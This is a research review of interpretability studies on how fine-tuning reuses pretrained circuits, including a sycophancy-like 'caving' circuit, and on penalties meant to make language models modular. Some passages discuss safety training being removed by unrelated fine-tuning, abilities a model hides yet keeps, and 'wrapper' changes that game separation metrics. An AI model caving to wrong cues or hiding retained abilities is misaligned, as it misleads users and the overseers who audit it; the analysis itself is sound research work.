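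Jain and colleagues conclude that a developer may accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on something unrelated. Their work also matters for deleting modules, because it shows that a model can stop showing an ability but still have it. Later experiments therefore use relearning tests. However, Jain and colleagues studied only learning rates that were typically ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining, and training at such low rates is likely to leave existing mechanisms intact. They also planted the shortcut that made the wrapper such an easy solution.

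### Following one bias through training

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) make the strongest recent case for reuse in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. Language models often give up a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue, such as "I think the answer is B", that points to a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues call this caving. A common explanation is that models learn it in alignment training, because human raters like to be agreed with and the model learns to please them. If so, fine-tuning built the machinery for caving, and a base model, which has only been pretrained, should not have it.

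The researchers used multiple-choice questions and four types of cue: a user's suggestion, an invented earlier reply in which the model had chosen the wrong option, irrelevant information about that option, and a worked example with the wrong answer. For every question on which a cue changed a correct answer, they patched attention heads one at a time, resetting each head's output at the last token of the prompt to its value without the cue. They then patched the eight most effective heads together on other questions. This reversed 92% of the cue-induced errors in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In two models, they also left out one type of cue when selecting the heads, and the heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors that type caused. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect is spread across more heads,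 and the top eight reversed only 44% of the errors.

To see whether fine-tuning had changed these heads, Gupta and colleagues copied weights from the base model into a fine-tuned one, an early stage of the open model Tulu-3-8B. For six of the important heads, they copied the query weights, which determine what a head looks for, and the output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. The fine-tuned model chose the wrong cued option on 80% of the test questions before the copying and on 81% to 82% after it. Copying weights can change behaviour in this set-up, since the base model's caving rose from 21% to 57% when the researchers gave it the feed-forward weights of the fine-tuned model's first two layers.

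The copied heads still received their input from the fine-tuned model's other layers, so the test rules out only the heads' own query and output weights as the source of the relevant change. Some of that change may lie in the first twelve layers. With those layers copied from the fine-tuned model, the base model caved on 90% of the questions and answered 72% correctly without a cue, close to the fine-tuned model's 74%.

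The format of the test largely explains why base models appear to cave so little, even if they already have the heads. In chat format, where markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, the Llama-3.1-8B base model caved on none of the questions that it and its official chat version both answered correctly, while the chat version caved on 48%. But the base model rarely answers correctly in this format, so there are few correct answers that a cue could change. In plain text, which both models can read, the base model caved on 75% and the chat version on 58%. Four of six base models caved significantly more often than their fine-tuned versions in plain text. OLMo-2-7B caved more often after fine-tuning, rising from 33% to 43%, though this rise was no longer significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers.

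Very little training was enough to make a base model cave in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base with LoRA for 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. Its caving rose to between 86% and 94%, compared with 80% for the Tulu model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads from the official chat version reversed 54% to 73% of the new errors. Even 200 examples of computer code had nearly the same effect on caving. With no training at all, eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69%. Fifty steps can hardly have built a new circuit that uses the same heads as the official model, so the training must mostly have activated something already there. These quickly trained models are poor substitutes for a finished assistant, though. Without a cue, they answered only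 about half of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the Tulu model.

#### What reinforcement learning added

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 publish their models after each stage of training, so the researchers could examine the last stage separately. This stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and it follows direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew during this last stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was Tulu's 70-billion-weight model, in which reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-weight model.

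Gupta and colleagues suspected that the model now directed its attention differently. A head's attention pattern records how strongly each position in the text draws on each earlier position. They ran both versions of a model on the same prompt, stored the patterns from six middle layers, and then ran each version again with the other's patterns in those layers. All other computation used the model's own weights. They measured the result as

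*M* = (cue effect after the swap − own cue effect) / (other version's cue effect − own cue effect).

Suppose the cue raises the probability of the wrong option by 0.30 in the earlier version and by 0.36 in the later one, and the swap brings the earlier version to 0.34. Then *M* is 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67. For suggested answers, *M* was 0.72 or 0.73 in Tulu, depending on which version received the other's patterns, and 0.61 or 0.62 in OLMo. The attention patterns of six layers therefore account for most of the change from this stage of training. These layers lie directly below the first of the heads that attend to the cued option. In Tulu, changing the attention of those heads alone did not move behaviour towards the other version at all. In that model, at least, reinforcement learning seems to have changed the input to the old circuit.

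Not all the controls worked. The researchers had decided beforehand that the six middle layers must move behaviour more than twice as far as any comparison set of layers. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17 moved behaviour by 0.63 to 0.74. Layer 17 contains the head that contributes most to the wrong answer. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, excluding layer 17 and the other suspected layers, and all stayed below 0.3. This is reassuring, but they found the explanation on the same questions that had produced the failure. With two new types of cue, the swap gave values of 0.48 to 0.78 in the three cases they could measure, and one random set in Tulu reached 0.47.

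In total, thirteen of their preset rules failed. They also tried to transfer the effect by scaling attention to the cue, aiming for an *M* of at least 0.6 in four tests, but reached 0.51 in one of them. The circuit matters much less outside multiple choice. When models answered freely, patching it reversed only 16% of the errors in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama, and in Llama patching a random set reversed almost as many. The evidence that fine-tuning did not build these heads is good, because the weight copies, the plain-text tests and the short training runs independently support that conclusion. The account of how reinforcement learning strengthens the bias is more tentative, because it depends on two models and fewer than 60 questions for each.

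### Learning what the base model cannot do

Llama could already keep track of boxes before it was fine-tuned on arithmetic, and the base models already caved. Studies of abilities that a model already has are likely to find that fine-tuning improved an old circuit, and can hardly find a new one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made this objection to the earlier work in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* and chose tasks that their models did badly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences.

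They extracted a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints. Their circuits consist of nodes, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and edges, the connections through which one node influences another. They scored the edges with a variant of attribution patching and kept the top 5%. For nodes and edges separately, they then calculated a rate of change,

rate = average number that enter or leave between checkpoints / number in the first circuit.

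Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The nodes stayed mostly the same, but information moved between them along different routes, especially in the middle layers. The pattern was similar with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and in two other models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights. The largest model changed the most. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning formed new circuits.

Comparing nodes with edges is a weak argument for this, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. A head with 20 edges can lose 19 of them and still count as unchanged. Circuit extraction is also uncertain, and the first circuit is an odd basis for comparison because it describes how the model arrives at mostly wrong answers. Wang and colleagues provide better support with a more practical experiment. They picked the five layers whose edges had changed most and fine-tuned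 the original model again, with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. Accuracy on the additions and subtractions reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers had the higher rank. On the sequences, the accuracies were 92.2% and 81.7%. The altered edges therefore indicate where the model has to change to learn.

New connections between existing components need not contradict the studies of reuse. Wang and colleagues also studied two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the original model solved under 1%. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division, then compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems. Of the 1,000 strongest edges in each, 470 were the same. The circuits for the two simpler skills shared only 357. Fine-tuning may therefore teach a model a new skill by combining circuits it already has.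 But ordinary training does change the connections between modules when a task requires it, which matters to a designer who wants to control those connections.

### Equal outputs, different computation

Two fine-tuned models can also produce the same answers in different ways. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, cut models in two at a fixed layer, about 60% of the way up, and combined the halves. The lower half can come from the base model or from its fine-tuned descendant, and so can the upper half, which gives four combinations. For each, Zhou measured *Y*, the lead of the word that the fine-tuned model prefers over the base model's choice, in logits (the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities). With the lower half first in each bracket,

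Δ(base) = *Y*(base, tuned) − *Y*(base, base)

Δ(tuned) = *Y*(tuned, tuned) − *Y*(tuned, base)

*C* = Δ(tuned) − Δ(base).

Δ(base) is what the fine-tuned upper layers achieve on top of the pretrained lower layers, and Δ(tuned) is what they achieve on top of the fine-tuned lower layers. If *C* is near zero, the upper layers work about equally well with either set. If *C* is large, they depend on something the lower layers learned during the same fine-tuning.

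The upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, add 3.43 logits when they follow the base model's lower layers and 3.28 when they follow OpenMath2's own, so they don't depend on changes that training made to the lower layers. The upper layers of instruction-tuned models depend more on such changes. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned upper layers added an average of 0.76 logits after the base model's lower layers and 2.44 after the tuned lower layers.

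These models differ in many respects, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment. Zhou trained two copies of the same base model to give the same answers to the same questions in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, or text spelled backwards. One copy received the format request in ordinary English, and the other received it as a made-up code, such as "::DAX::", whose meaning it had to learn. Both copies followed their instructions almost perfectly, but *C* was higher with the codes than with English, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was positive in each of six pairs of training runs.

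This makes sense if fine-tuning reuses whatever it can. The base model's lower layers already detect when a sentence asks for JSON, so the upper layers only have to act on it. But nothing in those lower layers connects "::DAX::" with JSON, so the model has to learn the connection, and may well learn part of it in the lower half. Zhou does not claim that each new behaviour requires a new circuit, and in two of the three Llama runs with codes *C* was still negative. The experiment does show that correct outputs don't reveal how the computation is divided among a model's layers, even when the base model and target answers are the same. Someone who wants a particular module to determine whether a request is refused can't verify that it does from the refusals.

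### What a prompt can do without training

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has, a well-chosen prompt should often do nearly as much. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They turned three language models into "experts" in six domains, including social, numerical and spatial thinking. They made one set of experts with only a prompt and the other by training LoRA weights on text from the domain. They then used each expert's internal activations to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening to the same text in a scanner.

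For every domain, the researchers ranked the six experts by how well each predicted activity in the brain areas associated with that domain, relative to the rest of the brain. They then subtracted the matching expert's average rank from 3.5, the average expected by chance, so a positive score means that the matching experts ranked better than chance. The score was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. Over all 62 participants, the prompted experts scored 0.49, 0.17 and 0.26 in the three models, and the fine-tuned experts scored 0.34, 0.37 and 0.36. Fine-tuning moved the experts' internal representations 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, but this did not improve the match with the brain.

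Since a prompt changes no weights, Sourati and colleagues infer that specialisation amplifies a structure that is already present. This is almost true by definition for prompting, but only suggestive for fine-tuning, because different internal changes can produce similar scores, just as they can produce identical answers. The two methods also succeeded with different experts. The spatial experts matched their brain areas when the researchers made them by prompting but not by fine-tuning, while the numerical experts did better after fine-tuning. The effects are also small, with a score of 0.35 moving the matching expert up by about a third of a place. Still, the study gives designers a comparison that requires no extra training, which they can use alongside the control model. If a prompt makes the original model look as modular as the specially trained one, the training has accomplished little.

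### Why gradient descent prefers old features

A very simple network shows why training would favour reusing features from pretraining. Suppose each input feature passes through one weight *w* in the first layer and one weight *v* in the second, so its effect on the output is *β* = *vw*. Gradient descent changes *v* in proportion to *w*. If pretraining has left one feature with *w* = 2 and another with *w* = 0.01, and all the *v*s start at zero, then one step in response to the same error changes the first feature's *v* 200 times as much as the second's, and its *β* 40,000 times as much. The first feature therefore corrects the error before the second has much effect on the output.

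Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out the consequences for networks of this type, which they call diagonal linear networks. When there are many ways to fit the fine-tuning data, training arrives at the one with the lowest total penalty, although nobody has written a penalty into the objective. Each feature's share of it depends on a number *k*, given by

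√*k* = 2*c*(1 + *λ*)(1 + √(1 + (*β*₀/*c*)²)) + *γ*².

Here *β*₀ is the feature's effect after pretraining, and *c* is the overall size of the weights at the start of pretraining. The balance between the layers is *λ*, which approaches 1 if the first layer starts out much larger than the second and −1 if it starts out much smaller. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the second layer to the value *γ*. A larger *k* means a smaller penalty for using the feature, which is roughly *β*²/(2√*k*) for small effects.

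With *c* = 0.001 and both *λ* and *γ* at zero, √*k* is about 2 for a feature that had an effect of 1 after pretraining, and 0.004 for a feature that pretraining never used. Under the full formula, the penalty for an effect of 1 in the new task is about 0.23 for the old feature and 2.95 for the new one. Training will therefore produce a solution that uses several old features rather than one that uses a single new feature, provided that both fit the data.

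According to the formula, this preference disappears in three cases. If the initial weights are very large, *β*₀/*c* is close to zero and every feature has about the same *k*. A large *γ* has the same effect. If the second layer dominates, 1 + *λ* is close to zero and the pretraining term drops out. Where the preference remains, it helps only if pretraining learned features that the new task needs. If the task shares no features with pretraining, the network has to learn new ones, and the preference for old features makes this harder. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network that reuses old features as strongly as possible can't also have the strongest possible preference for solutions with few features. That second preference helps a network pick out the few features a task needs. Intermediate settings give some of both.

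Image classifiers behaved broadly as the theory predicts. The researchers trained a network on 98 classes of pictures and fine-tuned it on two others. It generalised better when they had initialised the early layers with smaller weights, and worse when they had initialised all the layers with larger ones. The theory's assumptions match language models much less closely. Features in a diagonal network never interact, so the network has nothing that resembles a circuit. The theory also assumes that the second layer is reset, which suits a classifier that gets new categories better than a language model that keeps its output matrix. Still, the theory fits the rough pattern in the experiments, in which fine-tuning relies on existing mechanisms for boxes and cues and changes more when the model has to learn sums it could not do or codes it has never seen.

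None of the training objectives in these experiments depends directly on internal structure. They reward correct or preferred outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same reward, however their circuits are arranged. Nothing in these objectives therefore pushes gradient descent far from the arrangement it starts with. A designer can add a term that penalises the old arrangement, for instance by penalising every connection that crosses a chosen boundary. Sparse post-training, which penalises connections in general, has already produced real reorganisation. The default tendency to keep old features would still work against such a term. The easiest way to satisfy it may be something like a wrapper, a small change that improves the measured separation but leaves the old circuit running underneath.

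## Can a penalty on connections divide a pretrained model into modules?

Two methods add a term to the training objective that depends on how a model's weights are arranged. Clusterability training rewards keeping a layer's weights within chosen groups of neurons. Brain-inspired modular training gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. Both methods produce networks that look well separated, but it is much less clear that they separate the functions of a pretrained model.

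### Measuring the separation of a matrix

Suppose we divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix *W* into *k* clusters, so that each cluster contains some of the inputs and some of the outputs. The clusterability of the matrix is then

*C* = Σ *Wᵢⱼ*² over the connections inside clusters / Σ *Wᵢⱼ*² over all connections.

If *C* is 1, no connection crosses from one cluster to another. If the clusters are of equal size and the weights follow no pattern, *C* is about 1/*k*, because that is the share of connections that happen to lie inside a cluster. Training then minimises

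loss = cross-entropy − *λC*,

where the cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts and *λ* determines how much separation counts.

A matrix with four inputs and four outputs has 16 weights. With two equal clusters, eight of them lie inside a cluster and eight cross between clusters. If the inside weights are all 2 and the crossing weights all 1, their squares sum to 32 and 8, so *C* is 32/(32 + 8) = 0.8. Halving the crossing weights raises *C* to 32/34, or 0.94. Doubling the inside weights also raises it to 0.94 (128/136), but leaves the crossing weights unchanged, so each cluster still passes the same signals to the other. Gradient descent on *C* alone would both shrink the crossing weights and grow the inside weights. At these starting values, it would change each crossing weight twice as fast as each inside weight.

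A high score also allows considerable exchange between clusters. With four equal clusters, three quarters of all connections run between clusters. At *C* = 0.97, a typical weight between clusters is a tenth as large as one within a cluster, but there are three times as many of them. If the inputs vary independently and by similar amounts, the signal an output receives from other clusters is still about 18% as large as the signal from its own.

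### Early work on image classifiers

The idea goes back to *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which began with a measurement. The researchers treated an entire image classifier as a graph, in which the neurons are points and the absolute size of a weight is the strength of the link between two of them. An algorithm divided the graph into 12 clusters, and they scored the division by its normalised cut:

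n-cut = Σ (weight of the links leaving a cluster / total weight of the links attached to its neurons), added up over all clusters.

Dividing this by 12 gives roughly the share of link weight that leaves a cluster. Networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, averaged 10.02, so about 84% of the weight left its cluster. Any network with a few large weights and many small ones is easy to cut, however the weights are arranged, so the researchers also tested copies with the weights shuffled at random within each layer. The shuffled copies came to 85%. The difference is tiny but reliable, since all five networks scored lower than all 50 of their own shuffled copies. An earlier draft of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls even its pruned networks, which had lost 90% of their weights, "still rather monolithic in an absolute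 sense".

Filan and colleagues also looked for the causes of clustering. They trained networks on a mixture of two kinds of picture, handwritten digits and sets of vertical lines to be counted. These networks were more clustered than networks trained on one kind alone but less clustered than networks trained on the other, whereas they should have been more clustered than both if different clusters handled different kinds of input. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a medicine cluster and a law cluster, though the researchers doubt that the result generalises, because the line pictures were so artificial. They also trained networks to add two different digits shown side by side and give the last digit of the sum. The gap in clustering between these networks and their shuffled copies was wider than for networks that saw two digits of the same class. Clusters evidently form more readily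 when a task has parts that a network can compute separately than when its inputs merely come in different kinds.

The researchers then added a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from its links. A graph made of four unconnected pieces has four eigenvalues of zero, so pushing these three down encourages the network to split, without specifying where. They tried this on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, ten with the penalty and ten without.

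| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty made the networks easier to cut, but shuffling the same weights made them easier still. The penalty had mostly changed the sizes of the weights and had not arranged them in clusters. With pruning, it also improved the arrangement, and seven of the ten networks were easier to cut than all of their shuffled copies, compared with four without the penalty. But accuracy was almost four points lower. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, the researchers could not induce clusters.

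#### Raising the score for free

They also found that a network can improve its score without becoming more modular. In many networks, you can make a neuron's output ten times smaller and the weights applied to it ten times larger without changing what the network computes. This rescaling can raise *C*. Suppose two of the four inputs in the earlier matrix have weights of 2 to the outputs in their own cluster and 0 to the others, while the remaining two inputs have weights of 1 to every output. *C* is then 20/24, or 0.83. If we make the first two inputs ten times smaller and their weights ten times larger, every output receives the same values as before, but *C* rises above 0.99.

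Filan and colleagues prevented this by rescaling every hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed total size after each training step. Later work on language models describes no such correction, although the same thing can happen there. For example, GPT-2 multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a learned number just before a feed-forward layer, so training can shrink that number and enlarge the corresponding weights.

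The most successful method in the 2021 paper changed the initial weights instead of adding a penalty. Before training, the researchers randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and then trained as usual. On handwritten digits, the n-cut after pruning was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary networks of the same size, with no loss of accuracy. Boundaries that exist at the start evidently tend to persist, which is a problem for anyone starting from a pretrained model, because its weights are already arranged in some other way.

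### Clustering a pretrained language model

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, replaced the eigenvalues with the share of a matrix's weight that lies inside clusters, a penalty that takes much less compute. They did not square the weights, so if the formula is taken literally, weights of +5 and −5 between clusters would cancel out and count as perfect separation. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, corrected this by squaring the weights, which gives the formula for *C* above. They also tested the method on language models, and used four clusters in most experiments.

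They first searched ordinary networks for clusters. In an image classifier, the best division into two clusters that their algorithm found had a *C* of about 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. They tried starting training with the penalty from such divisions, but any advantage disappeared as training went on. So they chose the clusters arbitrarily. The first quarter of a matrix's inputs and the first quarter of its outputs form the first cluster, and so on. The designers therefore fix only the division.

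The small language model Pythia-70m shows how far the penalty can move this score in two passes through the fine-tuning data:

| Clusters | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With four or more clusters, the pretrained model scored at about chance level. This is compatible with the specialised neurons that other researchers have found in pretrained models, because neurons can have distinct jobs without having distinct wiring. The scores after fine-tuning are less impressive than they look, because a strong enough penalty can always separate a matrix. Their significance depends on how much worse the model predicts as a result, and the paper doesn't report prediction loss beside them. The reported results use *λ* = 40, although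 the paper's table of settings lists 20. At 40, raising a single matrix's score from 0.25 to 0.97 improves the objective by about 29, whereas the entire cross-entropy of a language model is usually only a few units.

Golechha and colleagues therefore measured what they call maximum clusterability in GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text with the penalty on one matrix until *C* stopped rising or performance began to fall. They did this separately for the input and output matrices of each of the 12 feed-forward layers. In every layer except the first, the input matrix, which reads from the residual stream, reached a higher *C* than the output matrix, which writes to it. In another run, they applied the penalty to all 12 input matrices together.

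"Without loss of performance" is a weak condition here. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia normally makes a model better at predicting Wikipedia, so a penalised model can do worse than a control model and still show no decline. Wikipedia is also a narrow test, since GPT-2 might have lost some of its ability to continue a story or a computer program without any effect on this measure. And a maximum found for each matrix alone may not hold when all the matrices have to be separate at once, because the other layers may have compensated for the damage.

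### From specialised modules to smaller circuits

The February 2025 version claimed that separating the clusters also made them specialise. Its main evidence came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, trucks and deer. Golechha and colleagues ran the keep-only and remove-only tests on each of the four clusters in one layer of a classifier. One cluster could recognise most trucks on its own, and the network failed to recognise trucks without it. The same was true of another cluster for deer. The cluster for ships also helped recognise airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

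These tests are the right ones, but the February version reported them only for the clustered network. Any division of a small layer into four parts may leave one part with most of what the network needs to recognize trucks, so the result means little without the same tests on an ordinary network divided the same way.

For GPT-2, the researchers did have a control model. They took 1,000 samples that a model predicted correctly, left on only one of a layer's four clusters at a time, and counted how many clusters failed alone. All four failed on about 30% of the samples in the control model, but on only about 1% in the clustered model. The main text presents this as a sign of specialisation, because a single cluster is often enough in the clustered model.

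The paper's appendix suggests a different reading. In the clustered model, typically three of the four clusters each succeeded alone and one failed. If any of three clusters is enough, none of them is a specialist. In a layer of four specialists, one cluster would succeed and three would fail. The clusters may have become copies of one another, or the layer may have become less important, with the rest of the model doing its work. In the second case, the model would still predict correctly with all four clusters off.

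In July 2025, the researchers revised the paper and retitled it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They withdrew the claim, concluding from comparisons with control models that clustered models show no more specialisation than ordinary ones. For the revision, they also clustered Gemma, a Google language model with about a billion weights, and tested it on chemistry questions. These questions range from naming organic molecules to calculating reaction rates, which should give clusters a fair chance to specialise.

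*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) describes a gentler approach, which fine-tunes only selected communities of a model's parts that a network analysis had linked to cognitive skills. These parts changed more than randomly selected ones did, but accuracy was highest when all parts were fine-tuned, and no explicit specialisation appeared.

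#### The result that survived

The revised paper still reports smaller circuits on CIFAR-10. To find the circuit for a class, the researchers removed connections one after another as long as this did little harm, then counted those left. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more weights than those in the clustered network, ranging from 33% to 90% across the ten classes. On handwritten digits the average difference was about 38%. The procedure is too slow for language models, so there are no such figures for GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma. The CIFAR-10 figures of February 2025 are identical to those in the 2024 paper, although the penalty in the later paper squares the weights and the earlier one does not, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

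Smaller circuits would give an inspector fewer connections to examine, but they may have little to do with clusters. With four clusters, the penalty pushes three quarters of a layer's weights towards zero, and a network with many tiny weights has smaller circuits wherever those weights are. A fairer control would be a network trained to have just as many tiny weights, but without regard to cluster boundaries.

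Golechha and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect clustered networks to be simpler. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a layer with *n* neurons has room for at least about e^(*ε*²*n*/8) nearly independent directions, where *ε* is the tolerated overlap. For a layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, and an *ε* of 0.25, the formula gives e²⁴, or about 26 billion directions. For a cluster of 768 neurons it gives e⁶, or about 400, which makes about 1,600 for four clusters together. If each direction can represent a concept, the clustered layer has far fewer candidates to search.

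The calculation assumes that every concept stays within one cluster, but the penalty doesn't require this. The four clusters of neurons can still become active together, and the next matrix can read a pattern that extends over all of them. If concepts were confined to clusters, the loss of capacity would also be a serious drawback. The researchers acknowledge that making the network simpler reduces what it can express.

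### Why separate matrices still mix

The failure to specialise is less surprising if one follows a signal through a transformer. Imagine a residual stream with only two coordinates and a feed-forward layer with two neurons. Neuron 1 reads only coordinate 1, and neuron 2 reads only coordinate 2, so the input matrix has a perfect *C* of 1. But each neuron writes to both coordinates. If we ignore the neurons' non-linear function, we can multiply the two matrices to get the effect of the whole layer:

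(1 1; 1 1) × (1 0; 0 1) = (1 1; 1 1),

where a semicolon separates the rows. Every output depends equally on both inputs, and the product has a *C* of 0.5, which is the chance level. One perfectly separated matrix has separated nothing in the layer as a whole. The GPT-2 run that penalised all the input matrices together left the output matrices free to mix in just this way.

Penalising both matrices, with matching clusters, would keep the signals apart within a feed-forward layer. But all layers share the stream, so a signal that the first cluster computes in layer 3 can reach the second cluster in layer 4 through any attention head between them. To keep the signals apart throughout the model, designers would have to divide the stream the same way for every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, including those of the attention heads. They would also have to deal with normalisation, which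 divides the stream by its overall size before each layer reads it, so a large value in one cluster can weaken the signals in all the others. For language models, Golechha and colleagues clustered the feed-forward matrices and left attention heads for future work.

Complete separation of that kind would also be a problem, because the clusters would become independent models connected only at the output. A model that has to answer a legal question about a medical trial needs some exchange between them. Designers presumably want narrow, known channels, which a single number like *C* can't specify because it counts all crossing weight equally, whether or not the signals it carries should pass.

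One experiment suggests that even a fully clustered network may work the same way as an ordinary one. The researchers used the penalty to train a single-layer transformer from scratch to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The network solved the task completely, with every component fully clustered. Ordinary networks are known to solve this task by turning the numbers into waves of certain frequencies. The clustered network's number vectors showed much the same pattern of frequencies, so the researchers infer that it had learned the same algorithm.

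### Charging for distance

Brain-inspired modular training does not require anyone to choose clusters. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) began by noting that longer connections in a brain use more energy, space and time, so neurons that communicate a lot benefit from being close together. Neurons in an ordinary artificial network have no location, and swapping any two in the same layer, together with their weights, does not affect the training objective.

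Liu and colleagues therefore place the neurons of each layer along a line and stack the lines on top of one another. Their objective is

loss = prediction error + *λ*(Σ *d* |*w*| + *y* Σ |*b*|),

where *w* is the weight of a connection, *d* its length and *b* a neuron's bias, the constant added to its input. The length is

*d* = *A* |*x*₁ − *x*₂| + *y*,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two neurons' positions along their lines, from 0 to 1, *A* is the width of a line, and *y* is the distance between neighbouring layers. In their experiments with formulas, *A* was 2 and *y* was 0.1. A weight between two neurons at the same position then has a length of 0.1, while one that runs from the left edge to the right edge has a length of 2.1 and costs 21 times as much. If *A* is zero, position no longer matters, and what remains is a standard penalty, known as L1, that favours small and few weights of any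 kind.

Gradient descent handles this objective badly on its own. Suppose a useful neuron sits on the left but connects mainly to neurons on the right. To move it, training would have to weaken it gradually while building a replacement elsewhere, and predictions would get worse in the meantime. To avoid this, the method swaps neurons directly. Every 200 training steps, it takes the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and swaps each with whichever neuron in the same layer would shorten the connections most, if any swap would shorten them. A swap doesn't change the network's predictions, because each neuron keeps its connections.

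The clearest result comes from a network trained to compute two formulas from four inputs. The first formula, *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄), uses only the second and fourth inputs, and the second, (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³, uses only the other two. The trained network split into two parallel parts, one for each formula, with no visible connection between them. Its prediction error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. Nobody had specified in advance that the formulas were independent, so the penalty revealed real structure in the task. On two other sets of formulas, the error increased more, to roughly eight and eleven times its level without the method, although it was still small.

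A second experiment shows that modules can be separate without having distinct jobs. A network trained to add modulo 59 formed three separate branches, each with its own representation of the numbers, that all worked on the same problem. Removing one branch reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but if the branches agreed, the network should still work without one of them, so each branch probably supplies part of the evidence for the same answer.

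Designers also have little control over the outcome. Changing the initial weights by random amounts of around one millionth made the later layers of the finished network quite different, though the branches mostly stayed in the same places. Different random starting points gave still more varied arrangements. The method makes modules more likely, but it doesn't determine how many form, where their boundaries fall, or what each one does. The clusterability penalty gives designers more control, since it at least lets them draw the boundaries.

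### Does distance help to find circuits?

Liu and colleagues judged their networks mainly by looking at diagrams, which nobody can do with a model with billions of weights. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether their method also helps an automatic search for circuits. The networks again classified handwritten digits. To look for a circuit that detects circles, Nainani used activation patching between pictures such as a 3 and an 8, which differ mainly in whether the curves close. To look for one that detects straight lines, Nainani used pairs such as a 4 and a 9.

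Nainani compared the full method with an ordinary dense network and with three partial versions, so we can see which ingredient matters. The table gives the difference between the circuit's outputs and the whole network's (lower is better), and the share of connections in the circuit for circles.

| Training | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Connections in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
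| Dense | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% |
| Full method | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement over the dense network comes from L1, which has nothing to do with modules. For straight lines, L1 alone gives 1.38 and the full method 1.33, a difference well within the margin of error of about 0.3. For circles, the full method is clearly better on this measure, but the two circuits told the digits apart almost equally well, with accuracies of 97% and 96%. Adding distance does more to reduce the size of the circuits, which had less than half as many connections with the full method as with L1 alone. The search was hardly any faster, taking 94 seconds for circles with the full method and 95 seconds with the dense network.

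Nainani also raises the more fundamental concern that a network with few connections may pack several unrelated features into each remaining neuron. Its circuits would then be small and easy to draw but hard to understand.

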